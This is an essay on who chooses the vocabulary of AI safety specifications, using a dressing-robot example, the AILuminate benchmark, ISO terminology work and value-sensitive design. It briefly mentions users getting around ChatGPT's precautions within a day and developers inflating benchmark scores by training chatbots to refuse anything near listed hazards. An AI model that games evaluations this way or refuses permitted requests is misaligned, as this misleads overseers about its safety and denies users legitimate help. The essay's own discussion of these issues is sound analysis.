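# Participatory and pluralistic design of ontologies for AI safety specifications

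## What the vocabulary of a safety specification is, and what it leaves out

A safety specification states precisely what an AI system must or must not do, so that someone can check the system against it. It needs words for whatever it covers, such as people, actions, injuries and permissions. An ontology is an explicit list of the kinds of things, properties and relations that a system recognises, with rules on how they relate. The part that names harms is called the harm vocabulary, or the harm taxonomy when it sorts harms into broader and narrower categories.

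In participatory design, people other than the system's builders help choose these terms. Pluralistic design is meant to allow more than one way of dividing up harm, because different groups divide it differently. Both approaches respond to the fact that a check finds only what its vocabulary can name, so the people who choose the terms also decide, often without meaning to, which harms anyone will look for.

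### Guaranteed safe AI

The problem is most acute where engineers want proofs. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) use "guaranteed safe" for approaches that try to prove an AI system safe, or at least to put a firm upper limit on the chance that it breaks its specification. They think testing alone cannot provide such a guarantee. They point out that testers spent months on ChatGPT before its release, but users found ways around its precautions within a day.

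The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of the AI system's surroundings that predicts the effects of the system's actions. The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. The verifier is an algorithm that determines whether the system meets the specification, or how likely it is to do so, provided the world behaves as the model predicts. It also produces a certificate that outsiders can audit.

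Let S be the set of possible states of the world, A the set of actions the system can take, and O the set of observations it can make. The system's policy π selects actions based on past observations and actions. The world model m takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what comes next. It returns a set because the modellers may be unsure which distribution is right. The specification ψ takes π and m and returns a number between 0 and 1. The verifier computes or estimates ψ(π, m), and the system counts as guaranteed safe if the result falls within a permissible range.

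The choice of states (S), actions (A) and observations (O) sets a specification's vocabulary before anyone writes a rule. Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to describe the world finely enough to express the specification. If the states, actions and observations all leave out a distinction, the specification ψ cannot express it, and giving the verifier more computing power will not change that.

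*Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), pays for an open-source toolkit that fleets of AI agents can use to model critical software and infrastructure and prove things about them. ARIA had also planned to build specialised AI systems to use the toolkit, but it dropped that part of the plan because frontier models were improving so fast, as it explained in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025).

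In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis as revised in May 2026, Ammann expects that if AI agents take over the work of proving, trust will concentrate in the specifications and the assumptions around them, since people will still have to read and judge those for themselves. The programme is also looking for what Ammann calls a meta-ontology, a common base in which the modelling languages of different fields can coexist. This would settle how a modeller may describe a power grid or a drug supply chain, but not which harms the vocabulary has names for.

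### A robot that dresses people

Every statement in a formal specification draws on a finite set of symbols, its signature. A small example shows how much hangs on that set. Feng, Townsend and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing and Debugging Normative Requirements via Satisfiability Checking*, use a robot that helps patients to dress, and give it this rule, in a formal language close to plain English: "when DressingRequest then DressingStarted within 10 minutes unless curtainsOpen". The rule has three symbols of its own:

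- DressingRequest, an event: the patient asks for help with dressing.
- DressingStarted, an event: the robot begins.
- curtainsOpen, a measure, meaning a quantity that has some value at every moment.

The remaining words ("when", "then", "within", "unless") belong to the language itself, and the ten minutes to ordinary arithmetic.

The verifier treats a morning with the robot as a trace, which is a sequence of moments, each with a clock time, the events that occurred and the value of every measure. The rule holds of a trace if every DressingRequest that occurs with the curtains closed is followed by a DressingStarted within ten minutes. The symbols in the rule have fixed semantics, which means that each has one exact meaning that doesn't change for as long as anyone makes or uses a proof. Without fixed semantics, DressingStarted might mean "the robot has picked up the shirt" to the engineer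 who ran the proof and "one sleeve is on" to the inspector who relies on it, so the proof wouldn't establish what the inspector thinks it does.

On Monday a patient asks for help with the curtains closed, and the robot starts dressing her four minutes later. On Tuesday she makes the same request and the robot again starts after four minutes, but it grips her arm and turns her round without asking, when she had asked only for help with her clothes. Both mornings produce the same trace: a DressingRequest at minute zero, a DressingStarted at minute four, and curtains closed throughout. A rule written with the three symbols therefore cannot forbid what the robot did on Tuesday without also forbidding what it did on Monday.

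Measurement fails in the same way. A manager who wants to know how often the robot handles people without asking can't find out from its logs, because they have no entry for it. The patient can complain to a nurse, and the nurse can write a letter, but the robot's record has no field for the complaint's subject.

This is a different fault from a missing rule. The current rule only removes the robot's duty to start within ten minutes, so the robot could still undress someone in front of an open window. Anyone who notices this can fix it using the existing vocabulary: `when DressingRequest and curtainsOpen then not DressingStarted within 10 minutes`. Feng and colleagues built a tool that checks for such gaps. Stakeholders describe a behaviour they do not want, and the tool works out whether the rules would permit it. Because they have to describe the behaviour in the same vocabulary, the tool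 can find missing rules but not missing words.

Suppose somebody adds two events, ReachForPerson and HoldPerson, and a measure, personAgreed. They can then write a rule (when ReachForPerson then not HoldPerson within 1 minute unless personAgreed) and count the times the robot broke it. Because the semantics is fixed, somebody must also decide whether a nod makes personAgreed true, whether Monday's yes covers Tuesday, and whether a daughter can agree on behalf of a mother with dementia. The robot then needs some means of detecting whatever counts as agreement. An engineer can answer these questions quickly, but people who need help with dressing might answer them differently.

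### Why a definition of harm does not close the gap

A general ban on harm is too vague to replace the list. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose specification includes keeping people from harm, with no further detail. They recognize that this requirement is not yet a specification, because "harm" is a vague predicate with edge cases where people disagree about whether anyone was harmed.

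Their appendix sketches a more exact version using causal models, which are diagrams of variables with equations for how each depends on others. One variable is the outcome, and each of its possible values has a utility between 0 and 1. The model also includes a default utility, the level normally expected in the circumstances. An event harms someone if it causes an outcome with a utility below the default, and if some alternative event would have led to a better outcome.

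We can apply this definition to the patient with invented numbers. Suppose the possible outcomes are "dressed on time" (utility 1), "dressed late" (0.5) and "not dressed" (0), with a default of 0.5. On Tuesday she was dressed on time, so the utility is 1, well above the default, and by the definition no harm occurred. To get another result, someone must split "dressed on time" into two outcomes and give one of them a low utility. The definition is a good account of harm once the outcomes have been chosen, but it doesn't determine which outcomes to include. Dalrymple and colleagues offer it only as a starting point.

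A more promising approach is to let a neural network learn what "harm" means from examples and to use the result as a symbol in the specification. Dalrymple and colleagues put this at level 4 on a scale of specifications that runs from 0 (none) to 7 (everything humans might want, in every context). A network might well generalise from rough handling to unasked handling, but nobody can tell by reading the specification whether it will. The people who label the training examples now choose the vocabulary, and their choices are harder to see.

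### Looser vocabularies

Much of what people call AI safety specification is informal. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, group their questions under headings such as self-harm or hate speech. Content filters assign messages to similar headings and block some of the messages. Developers also publish policies on how their models should behave. The terms in all of these are ordinary words, and a human reviewer or another AI model decides case by case what falls under them.

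Gaps in such vocabularies are less serious than gaps in a signature, because readers can interpret the words they have. A reviewer who has only the heading "physical harm" can still decide that it covers gripping a patient's arm without being asked. But the next reviewer may decide otherwise, and nobody can prove anything about a system using words whose meaning varies from reader to reader.

Most participatory work so far concerns this looser kind of vocabulary. This is unsurprising, since a patient can dispute a heading without learning any logic, but it limits what we can learn from this work about formal specifications. Workshop participants can usefully add "unwanted touching" to a list of harms without having to define when personAgreed is true.

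### What falls into "other"

The general point about naming is older than AI safety. In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) studied classifications of diseases, nursing work and race under apartheid, and concluded that each category "valorizes some point of view and silences another". They consider this inescapable, however good the designers, but also an ethical choice, and therefore dangerous even where it is not bad.

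Bowker and Star describe a classification system as a set of boxes into which people put things to get some kind of work done. Ideally it follows consistent principles, its boxes do not overlap, and there is a box for everything. They found no working system that meets these conditions and doubt that one could. Their most telling example is the classification of causes of death. British records for 1650 include nine people who died of grief. By 1930 the international list treated starvation as misfortune if the victim was an adult and as homicide if the victim was a child. The physical facts may be the same in both deaths, but only the homicide heading implies that somebody is to blame.

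A residual category is the "other" class for whatever a classification has no name for. Star (2010) observed in *Residual Categories* that such categories are ordinary; most opinion surveys have a "none of the above". Star traced an interest in the subject to a childhood in Rhode Island, where children greeted a newcomer by asking "what are you?" They expected some mixture of Italian, French or Portuguese, and the answer "half Jewish, one quarter Scottish and one quarter English" drew puzzled looks.

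The dressing robot lacks even these. A harm taxonomy with an "other" heading at least records what did not fit, so somebody can review those cases later and might find that half of them concern the same thing. A formal signature has no such record unless its designers add one. Without it, an event that has no symbol does not appear in the trace at all.

Bowker and Star want designers to keep exploring what "other" categories hide, and to build classifications that people can rearrange as they learn more. Their historical and ethnographic evidence strongly supports the claim that naming burdens people, some more than others. It does not establish that any particular way of choosing names would have spared those people, which advocates of participatory methods need to show.

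### Two disputed questions

The advice to keep a classification open to rearrangement conflicts with fixed semantics, and the first dispute is over whether proofs can remain valid when the vocabulary changes. A certificate holds for one specification and one world model. If engineers add HoldPerson to the robot's signature, the old certificate does not cover the new event, and if they change what DressingStarted means, the certificate may no longer apply at all. Those who want a single expert vocabulary argue that there can be no guarantee without a stable vocabulary. Their opponents reply that a guarantee against the wrong list of harms is not worth much, and some of them think engineers can extend a vocabulary without discarding existing proofs.

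The other dispute is about power. An affected group is the people who bear the consequences of a system, whether or not they use, buy or build it. Here, that means the patients. "Stakeholder" is a wider term that also includes the lawyers, ethicists and engineers a project consults. Being consulted is different from holding a decision right, which is the authority to settle, block or reopen a choice. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the risk criteria in a specification should ideally come from collective deliberation. Ammann hopes for specifications close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection, and ARIA has set up a strand of research with that aim. But people can deliberate about how much of a risk to accept only once the risk is on the list. A project could ask every patient in a care home how long a delay is tolerable and never ask whether the robot should get permission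 before it touches them. The question is whether any of the available methods would let those patients put HoldPerson into the specification over the manufacturer's objection, or only let them mention it.

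## The case for one vocabulary fixed by experts

Suppose three care homes use the same dressing robot, and each lets its patients name what they object to. The first home counts cases of HoldPerson without agreement, the second counts "rough handling", and the third counts "loss of dignity". At the end of the year they report 40, 12 and 90 cases. These invented figures don't show which home has the worst problem, and adding them wouldn't give a meaningful total, because the homes count different things. If the robot takes a patient's arm gently but without asking, the first home counts a case, the third probably does, and the second does not.

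People who want one vocabulary fixed by experts start from cases like this. They can agree that the patients have a real grievance, but they think it will lead to a better robot only if somebody can count it, compare it across homes and test the next model for it. That requires the words to mean the same thing everywhere. Anyone who wants proofs also has a logical reason to keep meanings fixed.

### Comparing results and pooling incidents

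AI safety is a long way from having shared terms. The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of existing classifications of AI risk. According to its *Repository Update* (2025), nine newly added frameworks brought in about 200 more categories, for a total of over 1,700 coded risks. Many of these are presumably the same harm under different names, but someone has to read the definitions to confirm it.

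Inconsistent vocabulary causes practical problems. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), which reports on a meeting of more than 45 researchers, engineers and policy specialists, found that people who moderate online content and people who work on responsible AI use different terms and harm frameworks, which makes it harder for them to share tools. It also lists the lack of standards among the reasons safety measures are slower and more expensive to deploy. This evidence is practitioners' experience, not measurement, but it is fairly persuasive because these practitioners are not advocates of a single expert list, and their report asks for broader harm taxonomies and more say for the communities that AI harms most.

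Incident reports raise the same problem. The AI Incident Database is a public collection of reports of things that went wrong. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes how the tracker uses language models to sort these reports into standard categories, so that policymakers can follow trends. A trend is visible only if a category covers the same kinds of events this year as last year. However, the tracker sorts the reports by five taxonomies, so reports can evidently be pooled without a single taxonomy, as long as whoever uses a taxonomy applies it to all the reports in the same way.

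Biologists have taken the argument further. The OBO Foundry is a collective that maintains ontologies for cell types, chemicals, anatomy and other domains, which laboratories use to label their data. Smith, Ashburner and colleagues, who set out its principles in 2007, observed that ontologies had been so useful for combining data that people had built too many, and the surplus was now making data harder to combine. The Foundry's remedy is to have one ontology for each domain, with no overlap between them. A group that needs a term from a neighbouring domain uses the existing one, with its identifier, instead of writing its own.

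The Foundry has several reasons for this rule. If one laboratory labels its data by cell type and another by chemical, a third can combine the two sets without contradictions. The rule also means that nobody has to write mappings, which are stated links between a term in one vocabulary and a term in another, such as "narrower than". Mappings take a lot of work to write, and they break when either vocabulary changes. Finally, the people who know most about cells look after the cell terms, and everyone else knows where to send a correction.

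The rule suits subjects with clear boundaries. Chemicals and cell types, for example, are distinct enough for two groups to work on them separately. What the robot did on Tuesday might belong in an ontology of injury, of consent or of dignity, but the Foundry's rule would allow only one of them to include it. Somebody would have to choose which one, and the choice would affect whether an inspector treats the event as an accident or as a wrong.

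### Who chose AILuminate's twelve hazards

The nearest thing to a common harm vocabulary for chatbots is AILuminate, a benchmark from MLCommons, a non-profit association whose board includes companies and academics. It consists of prompts designed to draw out dangerous, illegal or otherwise undesirable answers. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILUMINATE*, sort the hazards into three groups:

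- **Physical:** violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, and indiscriminate weapons.
- **Nonphysical:** nonviolent crimes, intellectual property, defamation, hate, and privacy.
- **Contextual** (harmful in some settings only): sexual content, and specialised advice on elections, finance, health or law.

The official test has 1,000 prompts for each category. MLCommons grades a system by comparing it with a reference system. A grade of "Good", for example, means the system gave between half and one and a half times as many violating answers as the reference. Grades for different systems would not be comparable if every developer chose its own categories.

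*Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024) describes how a small number of its authors wrote most of the original list over ten weeks, with comments from the working group at weekly meetings. These authors reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies and interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group. They gave priority to hazards that were widely recognised internationally as crimes, or that posed a particularly heightened risk to society or to individuals. This produced 13 categories. The 2025 version has 12 because elections now come under specialised advice.

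Anyone can join the working group, which chooses hazards by consensus. But as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, most of its members are researchers and engineers. The main authors include employees of NVIDIA, Meta and Google DeepMind, and one of the three chairs works at Google. Google and Meta are also among the companies whose systems MLCommons tested first. Anyone who wanted to add a thirteenth hazard would in practice have to join the group and persuade these people.

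A hazard might be left off the list for reasons unrelated to how serious it is. AILuminate tests one prompt and one answer at a time, so MLCommons leaves out hazards that appear only over a longer exchange, and gives bias as its example. A separate group is developing a test for bias, but to make the subject measurable it has narrowed it to stereotypes about men and women in English-speaking American settings. The list also has no residual category. An answer that does harm outside the twelve listed categories counts as acceptable, and annotators are instructed to judge by the written policy whatever they personally think.

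### How a word gets into ISO/IEC 22989

ISO/IEC 22989, first published in 2022, is the international standard for AI terminology. It covers AI in general and isn't a harm vocabulary, but it shows the formal process for fixing a term. Its drafters sit on Subcommittee 42 of a joint committee of two international standards organisations, ISO and IEC. Any national standards body interested in the subject has a right to a seat, and international organisations in liaison with ISO also take part.

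ISO/IEC JTC 1's *JTC 1 Business Plan 2025* (2026) counts 47 national bodies and more than 4,500 experts in the whole joint committee, but far fewer people work on any one document. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *List of Experts registered in sub-groups of JTC 1/SC 42* shows that India's experts for the working group on foundational standards include an academic from a technical institute, two people from an AI institute and one person who takes part in a personal capacity. The bureau notes beside three of the names that the person offered to contribute and then did not respond further.

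A new term starts in that working group, which makes a recommendation to the subcommittee. If the subcommittee agrees, the group drafts an amendment and the national bodies vote on it. ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42's *Resolutions from the 13th SC 42 Plenary* (2024) set a 36-month schedule for the first amendment, on generative AI, with publication due in October 2026. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), ran from August to November 2025. The draft has 17 new entries, none of them for a harm. They include "prompt", "token" and "large language model", which by then had been in everyday use for years. "Transformer" has two entries, each with its own number, so that other documents can cite the right one.

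Critics can fairly call ISO's process slow. Defenders could answer that a regulator or buyer who relies on a definition doesn't want it to change before the contract runs out, and that the vote gives each interested country a say it wouldn't have if one company published a glossary. But the votes belong to countries, and patients who wanted a word in the standard would have to persuade a national body, or an organisation that ISO has admitted as a liaison, to propose it for them.

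### Definitions that engineers can test

A shared word is of little use to engineers if they can't tell whether it applies. AILuminate's category of specialised advice shows how far a drafting group may go to prevent this problem. A chatbot's answer to a medical question is acceptable if it warns that the advice may be unreliable and tells the user to see a professional. The annotators check whether the answer contains advice and whether it contains a disclaimer, but not whether the advice is true.

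Because this heading only requires a disclaimer, two annotators with no medical training will nearly always agree on whether an answer passes. If the rule were "no harmful medical advice", a doctor would have to read every answer, and doctors would sometimes differ. The drawback is that a chatbot can recommend a fatal dose, add the disclaimer and pass. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this kind of limit when they write that the taxonomy classifies hazardous content and that they did not develop it to assess the risk of actual harm.

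*Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns, Stoneham and seven co-authors, 2025) applies the same test of practicality to the definition of harm. System safety is the branch of engineering that has for decades tried to reduce the risk of physical harm to people, property and the environment to an acceptable level. Governments and researchers have urged engineers to cover more kinds of harm for AI, especially systemic harms, the ways in which AI systems reinforce and reproduce harms across society. Fearnley and colleagues would add psychological harms, partly because social media has already led regulators to act on psychological risks, but would leave out systemic harms because these present "intractable practical challenges" for current safety methods.

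Their paper defends a limit on which harms to include, though not the old physical definition. For the dressing robot, their proposal would probably include the patient's distress at being turned round without warning. It would probably exclude a pattern, across a whole country, of the robot handling poor patients more roughly than rich ones. The limit is sensible for an engineer who has to sign a safety assessment, since a signature on something nobody can assess gives false comfort. But the limit depends on what today's methods can handle, so it gives no reason to think that the excluded harms are smaller or that nobody should record them.

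The risk of manipulation also favours a short list. If a developer can choose or reinterpret the headings, it can drop those on which its system does badly. MLCommons makes this difficult by requiring developers who publish a result to give the benchmark's version number and to mark results from retired versions as obsolete. However, anyone applying the standard may still switch off the two contextual categories where these don't suit the product.

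However, a short public list is easier to cheat in another way. A developer can train a chatbot to refuse anything that touches on the twelve topics, which raises its score without making it safer. MLCommons forbids this, keeps the official prompts secret and doesn't disclose which models do the grading. Much of the protection therefore comes from secrecy and the threat of a ban, which could protect a longer list too.

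### Deriving harms from verbs

Jebari and Greenberg (2026), in *Machine Understanding of Harms*, propose a way to get richer categories without consulting affected groups. This would address the criticism, often made of expert lists, that experts working alone produce thin ones. The method starts from verbs such as "puncture", "crush" and "poison". Philosophers call such words thick because they both describe and judge. A person who says that someone poisoned a guest reports how the guest was harmed and that it was wrong. With help from a language model, analysts break down each verb and list what a machine would need to track to recognise that kind of harm: the objects involved, their properties, the mechanism and the circumstances. These features can then serve as the basis for a harm ontology.

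The method might work well for the dressing robot. The English verb "manhandle" describes what the robot did to the patient on Tuesday. An analyst who broke down the meaning of that verb would find a person, physical contact, some force, and disregard for what the person wanted. Those components are close to HoldPerson and personAgreed, and the analyst would have found them without speaking to any patients. This counts against the view that only a workshop could have found those terms.

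But speakers coin verbs for the harms they have talked about. If people who need help with dressing suffer a harm that others rarely notice, there may be no common verb for it, and the analysis would have nothing to start from. An analyst who works in English will also find the distinctions that English happens to make. And although "manhandle" implies that the wishes of the person being handled matter, somebody would still have to decide what makes personAgreed true.

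### Suchman and Winograd on imposed categories

In the early 1990s the anthropologist Lucy Suchman and the computer scientist Terry Winograd argued over whether imposing categories from above is itself harmful. Their debate centered on The Coordinator, an office messaging program that Winograd had designed with Fernando Flores. Users had to label each message as a type of act, such as a request or a promise, from a short menu. The program then tracked users' obligations to one another. Its categories came from speech act theory, a philosophical account of how people do things by speaking.

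Suchman (1993) argued in *Do Categories Have Politics?* that The Coordinator imposed a discipline on its users. People in offices already have elaborate ways of sorting what they say to one another. The program replaced these with its designers' scheme, and it left a record that others could use to call people to account. Suchman compared this with an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks. Adults had the category "teenager", but young drivers called themselves hotrodders and decided among themselves who qualified, which gave them back some control over how others saw them. Suchman also pointed to a remark by Flores and his co-authors that the program had worked best where users were confident of their position and power. She concluded that the program helped to reproduce the existing order.

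In *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, Winograd (1994) argued that shared categories for requests and promises let people who will never meet cooperate. He compared them to bookkeeping. His grandfather at first ran his shop from one pocket, buying goods with the money in it and putting customers' money back. This worked until the business grew and he needed records, which the tax office wanted too. A firm with 10,000 employees around the world can't keep track of its money this way, and if every firm invented its own bookkeeping, none could match its accounts against another's. Winograd added that programmers only know how to build programs that work with fully specified categories, so objecting to categories as such means objecting to any use of computers to coordinate requests and promises.

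He also conceded that explicit categories had worked much better for managing engineering changes in a large factory than for researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that it is dangerous to believe that any scheme captures what matters to people in a situation. He also accepted that designers can produce such schemes successfully only with the participation of the people who live the situations described. Because of this last concession, one of the best-known defences of shared categories does not support leaving their design to experts alone.

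In her reply, *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) conceded that general categories are useful and can enable people as well as constrain them. She also granted that she had criticised what the designers wrote without studying the program in use. This weakens her original case, since the field reports she cited suggest that some users ignored the parts they disliked. But she held to her main question of who defines the categories and on whose behalf. Winograd had described his goal as effective coordination. Suchman answered that people in an organisation have different interests, so no single measure of effectiveness suits them all, and they must keep the right to object even to a technology that works.

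Winograd and Suchman still disagreed about what participation is for. Winograd recommended it because designs fail without it, which is a reason to consult people until the design succeeds. Suchman wanted the people described to keep a say afterwards, which is close to a right to decide. The bookkeeping story doesn't settle this, because it shows that firms need the same headings in their accounts, but those headings would work just as well if the clerks had chosen them. Similarly, the three care homes need one term for what the robot does, but their figures would be equally comparable whether the manufacturer or the patients had picked it. The case for experts is stronger when it comes to making the term testable, since somebody has to know what the robot's sensors can detect.

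## Starting from people's values: value-sensitive design

Patients know things about being handled that a sensor engineer doesn't, but they are more likely to say that the robot treats them like a parcel than to propose a symbol called HoldPerson. The computer scientist Batya Friedman and her colleagues have developed value-sensitive design since the 1980s as a method for turning remarks like this into features of a system. They define a value as anything that people consider important in life, though they concentrate on values with moral weight, such as privacy.

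### Three kinds of investigation

In *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, Friedman, Kahn and Borning divide value-sensitive design into three kinds of investigation. In a conceptual investigation, designers work out whom the system affects, which values are at stake and what each value means. In an empirical investigation, they use interviews, surveys and experiments to learn how people understand and rank those values, and later whether the design succeeded. In a technical investigation, they study how features of a technology help or hinder a value, or build new features to support it. Designers repeat these investigations several times, and what they learn in one can change the others.

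A project on browser cookies, the small files that websites store on a visitor's computer, shows how each step builds on the one before. The team started with the concept of informed consent and used the research ethics literature to break it into five criteria: disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness, competence and agreement. They then used these criteria to assess how two popular browsers had changed between 1995 and 1999. The browsers had improved, but they still accepted every cookie by default and didn't explain a cookie's possible harms or benefits. To fix these faults, the team built a version of the Mozilla browser with a sidebar that showed each cookie as it arrived. Trials led them to add a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, because people who face too many requests for consent may start answering by rote.

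The sixth criterion matters most for a harm vocabulary. The first five came from books, and a team that had stopped there would have had no term for the harm its own consent requests could do. However, the researchers themselves decided that the trials had revealed a new criterion and named it.

Friedman and colleagues want designers to consider everyone a system affects, not only its users. Direct stakeholders interact with the system or its output, and indirect stakeholders are the other people it affects. For example, doctors and insurers use a medical records system, but the patients whose privacy is at stake may never use it. In a study of office screens that showed a live view of a public plaza, the people crossing the plaza were indirect stakeholders. The researchers surveyed 750 of them and found that more women than men worried about their privacy. In the dressing robot's affected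 group, a patient is a direct stakeholder and a roommate whom the cameras also film is an indirect one.

A value can also change what a world model has to contain. UrbanSim is a simulation that predicts how a city will grow under different planning policies. Some residents value walkable neighbourhoods, but a simulation needs a finer spatial grid to represent walking than driving. The UrbanSim team treated this as a question of fairness, since a simulation that handled only cars would favour one form of transport. Without the finer grid, nobody could have stated a requirement about walking.

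### From dignity to a measurable event

Values are too general to guide an engineer directly, as the philosopher Ibo van de Poel (2024) explains in *Design for values*. His remedy is the values hierarchy, which has values at the top, norms below them and design requirements at the bottom. A norm states what respecting the value means in a particular setting, and a design requirement is something an engineer can build and test. For the dressing robot, one route down might be:

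1. **Value:** dignity, which the patients understand as control over what happens to their bodies.
2. **Norm:** ask before touching.
3. **Design requirement:** the gripper does not close on a person who has not said yes or nodded in the last 30 seconds.

The requirement supplies the symbols HoldPerson and personAgreed, and the three care homes could compare their counts of grips without agreement.

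IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide from a European project on digital farming, describes each of these steps as a translation from one layer into the next. None can be deduced from the layer before, so people have to decide what dignity means, which norm to adopt, why 30 seconds is the right figure, and what counts as agreement. A different norm was possible, for example, because a button that stops the robot at any moment would also give patients control over their bodies.

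Another group of patients might have different priorities from the start. They might have needed help dressing for years, find it tiresome to be asked about every sleeve, and mind being seen half-dressed much more.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Value | Dignity | Dignity |
| What it means | Control over one's body | Not being exposed to others |
| Norm | Ask before touching | Undress people in private |
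| Design requirement | No grip without a recent yes or nod | No garment comes off while the door is open |
| Symbols | HoldPerson, personAgreed | GarmentRemoved, doorOpen |

Neither group can express its complaint in the other's symbols. A robot could pass the first group's test and still undress people in full view of the corridor.

Van de Poel gives a similar example about privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little data as possible. If it means control, the app must let users decide who sees which data and change their minds later. If it means that data goes only where people would find it appropriate, such as to a doctor but not to an employer, designers have to find out what people consider appropriate before they build anything.

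Van de Poel recommends looking for requirements that people can agree on even when they disagree about a value. The two groups of patients could accept both rules, which would require a door sensor and a longer list. If people have to bargain, he warns, the result may reflect the views of the most powerful. He also thinks designers shouldn't accept stakeholders' values without question, because some people value discrimination. He wants a shared moral discussion to decide which values to accept, so that designers and their clients don't decide alone.

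An auditor can also use the hierarchy from the bottom up, by taking an existing requirement and asking what it is for. The rule that dressing must start within ten minutes might be there for the patient's comfort or for the morning staff rota. This is an easy way to find out whose values are already in a specification.

A weakness at the other end is harder to fix. Van de Poel says there are no good methods yet for checking whether a design embeds the values its designers intended. He also sees few good examples of projects that handled several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated. If the robot makes fewer unasked grips, it is meeting its requirement more often, but the home would still have to ask the patients whether they feel they have more dignity.

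### Values that change after deployment

A team could do all this well and still find its terms out of date a few years later. Van de Poel's *Design for value change* (2018) pointed out that little work on value-sensitive design had dealt with values that change while a system is in use. *How to Ensure that Changing Norms and Values Are Embedded* (2019), an interview with Delft Design for Values, uses the internet as an example. The internet's early developers wanted to keep everything that anyone posted, but people now want a right to be forgotten, and the system isn't set up for it.

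Van Der Weij, Steinert and colleagues (2023), in *Value Change and Technological Design*, a paper that van de Poel co-wrote, distinguish five kinds of change:

- A new value emerges, as sustainability did in the design of energy technology.
- An existing value becomes relevant to a technology, as health did for wind turbines once studies linked their noise to health problems among neighbours.
- Priorities shift, as when car designers began to pay more attention to cyclists and pedestrians.
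- A value changes its meaning. People felt that Google Glass, a pair of glasses with a camera, invaded their privacy even when it wasn't recording, so privacy came to cover shared space as well as data.
- The requirements change while the value stays the same. The European Union banned battery cages for hens, although animal welfare was already a recognised value.

When people's priorities shift, a specification may need only a new number. For example, if patients come to care more about being asked than about being dressed on time, ten minutes can become fifteen. The other kinds of change are more likely to require terms that the specification lacks.

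Van Der Weij and colleagues recommend that designers try to anticipate changes, test new technology on a small scale and keep monitoring values throughout a product's use. They also suggest three design strategies. People can alter an adaptable system, while one that is flexible in use serves different purposes without alteration. A value-robust design is good enough under several understandings of the relevant values, even if it is not the best under any of them. For the dressing robot, engineers could make it easy to add events to the signature, let each patient choose how the robot asks, or pick a slow way of moving that both groups of patients can accept.

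For value robustness, designers are supposed to write down several sets of values and choose the design that scores best on average. That design could still be very bad for one small group, and a group whose values nobody wrote down wouldn't affect the average at all. The problem with adaptability is that certificates can become outdated.

### IEEE 7000 and the ranking of values

IEEE, an international association of engineers, turned the gathering of values into an engineering process with its voluntary standard 7000-2021. ISO and IEC adopted it the following year as *Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2022). *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000* (Spiekermann and Winkler, 2022) explains how it works. Spiekermann and Winkler both belonged to the standard's working group, Spiekermann as vice-chair. They admire value-sensitive design but think it never gave companies a step-by-step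 process to follow.

A specialist called a Value Lead guides the project. The team and representatives of the stakeholders begin with three questions, which come from three moral theories:

- What good or harm would the system do if people used it at scale? (utilitarianism)
- What would it do in the long run to the character of the people it affects? (virtue ethics)
- Which of the team's own principles does it touch that they would want society to keep? (duty ethics)

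Where the local culture has its own ethical tradition, the standard encourages a fourth question based on that tradition. The choice of questions matters because different moral theories draw attention to different aspects of a technology, as *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy* (2022) concludes from an empirical comparison.

The team groups the answers into core values, such as privacy, and the qualities that serve them, such as informed consent. It draws on law and philosophy to add what stakeholders missed. Once the values are ranked, the team writes requirements for each, preferably with testable thresholds, and looks for threats that could stop the system from meeting them. A Value Register records each step so that an auditor can trace a technical feature back to the value behind it. For the dressing robot, the register would record why HoldPerson is in the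 signature.

The standard's duty to consult is loose. According to its abstract, the standard supports communication with "selected stakeholders". Spiekermann and Winkler list readiness to include a wide group among the conditions an organisation must meet. The standard lists that readiness in its introduction, which is formally not part of the standard, as one of several policies that make the process easier to apply.

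Executives and stakeholder representatives together rank the values by their importance to the organisation. Their criteria include whether stakeholders agree that the system is good for society, whether the organisation's leaders can accept responsibility for the priorities under their personal maxims, and whether the organisation can commit to those priorities in its business mission. Spiekermann and Winkler mention no veto for representatives who disagree with the result. *Building the ethical AI framework of the future* (2026), a comparison of frameworks, calls the IEEE 7000 series "highly developer-centric", which seems a fair description.

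The evidence that the process changes designs comes mostly from its advocates. Spiekermann and Winkler report that the chief technology officer of Yoma, a UNICEF platform, expected an 80–85% change in how one designs a system and would use the process again. They also report that the process went less well at a telemedicine company, where the business purpose was already fixed and managers had limited willingness to change it.

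The best recent example of the standard in use is a study of a chatbot that a European public employment service launched in 2024 to give career advice. In *The Value of Gen-AI Conversations*, Motnikar, Baum and colleagues (2025) applied the standard's scheme for describing values to the chatbot's logs. Five researchers read sample conversations and drafted a list of nine values and the ways the chatbot failed them. Coders then checked 593 answers from 187 sensitive conversations and marked a failure as "other" if it fitted no heading on the list. At a workshop, the team moved each of these cases under an existing heading or created a new one.

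They identified 32 kinds of failure. One is "misattribution", where the chatbot mistakes a personal characteristic for an interest, as when it suggested that an overweight person become a dietitian. MLCommons's twelve hazards include nothing like this, so the study is good evidence that examining one setting closely produces terms that a general list lacks.

But the researchers found these terms without asking users. People had written to the chatbot in more than fifty languages, and the team analysed only conversations in the dominant one. Job-seekers who wrote in other languages therefore had no influence on the categories, even though the team counted migrant status as a sign that a conversation was sensitive.

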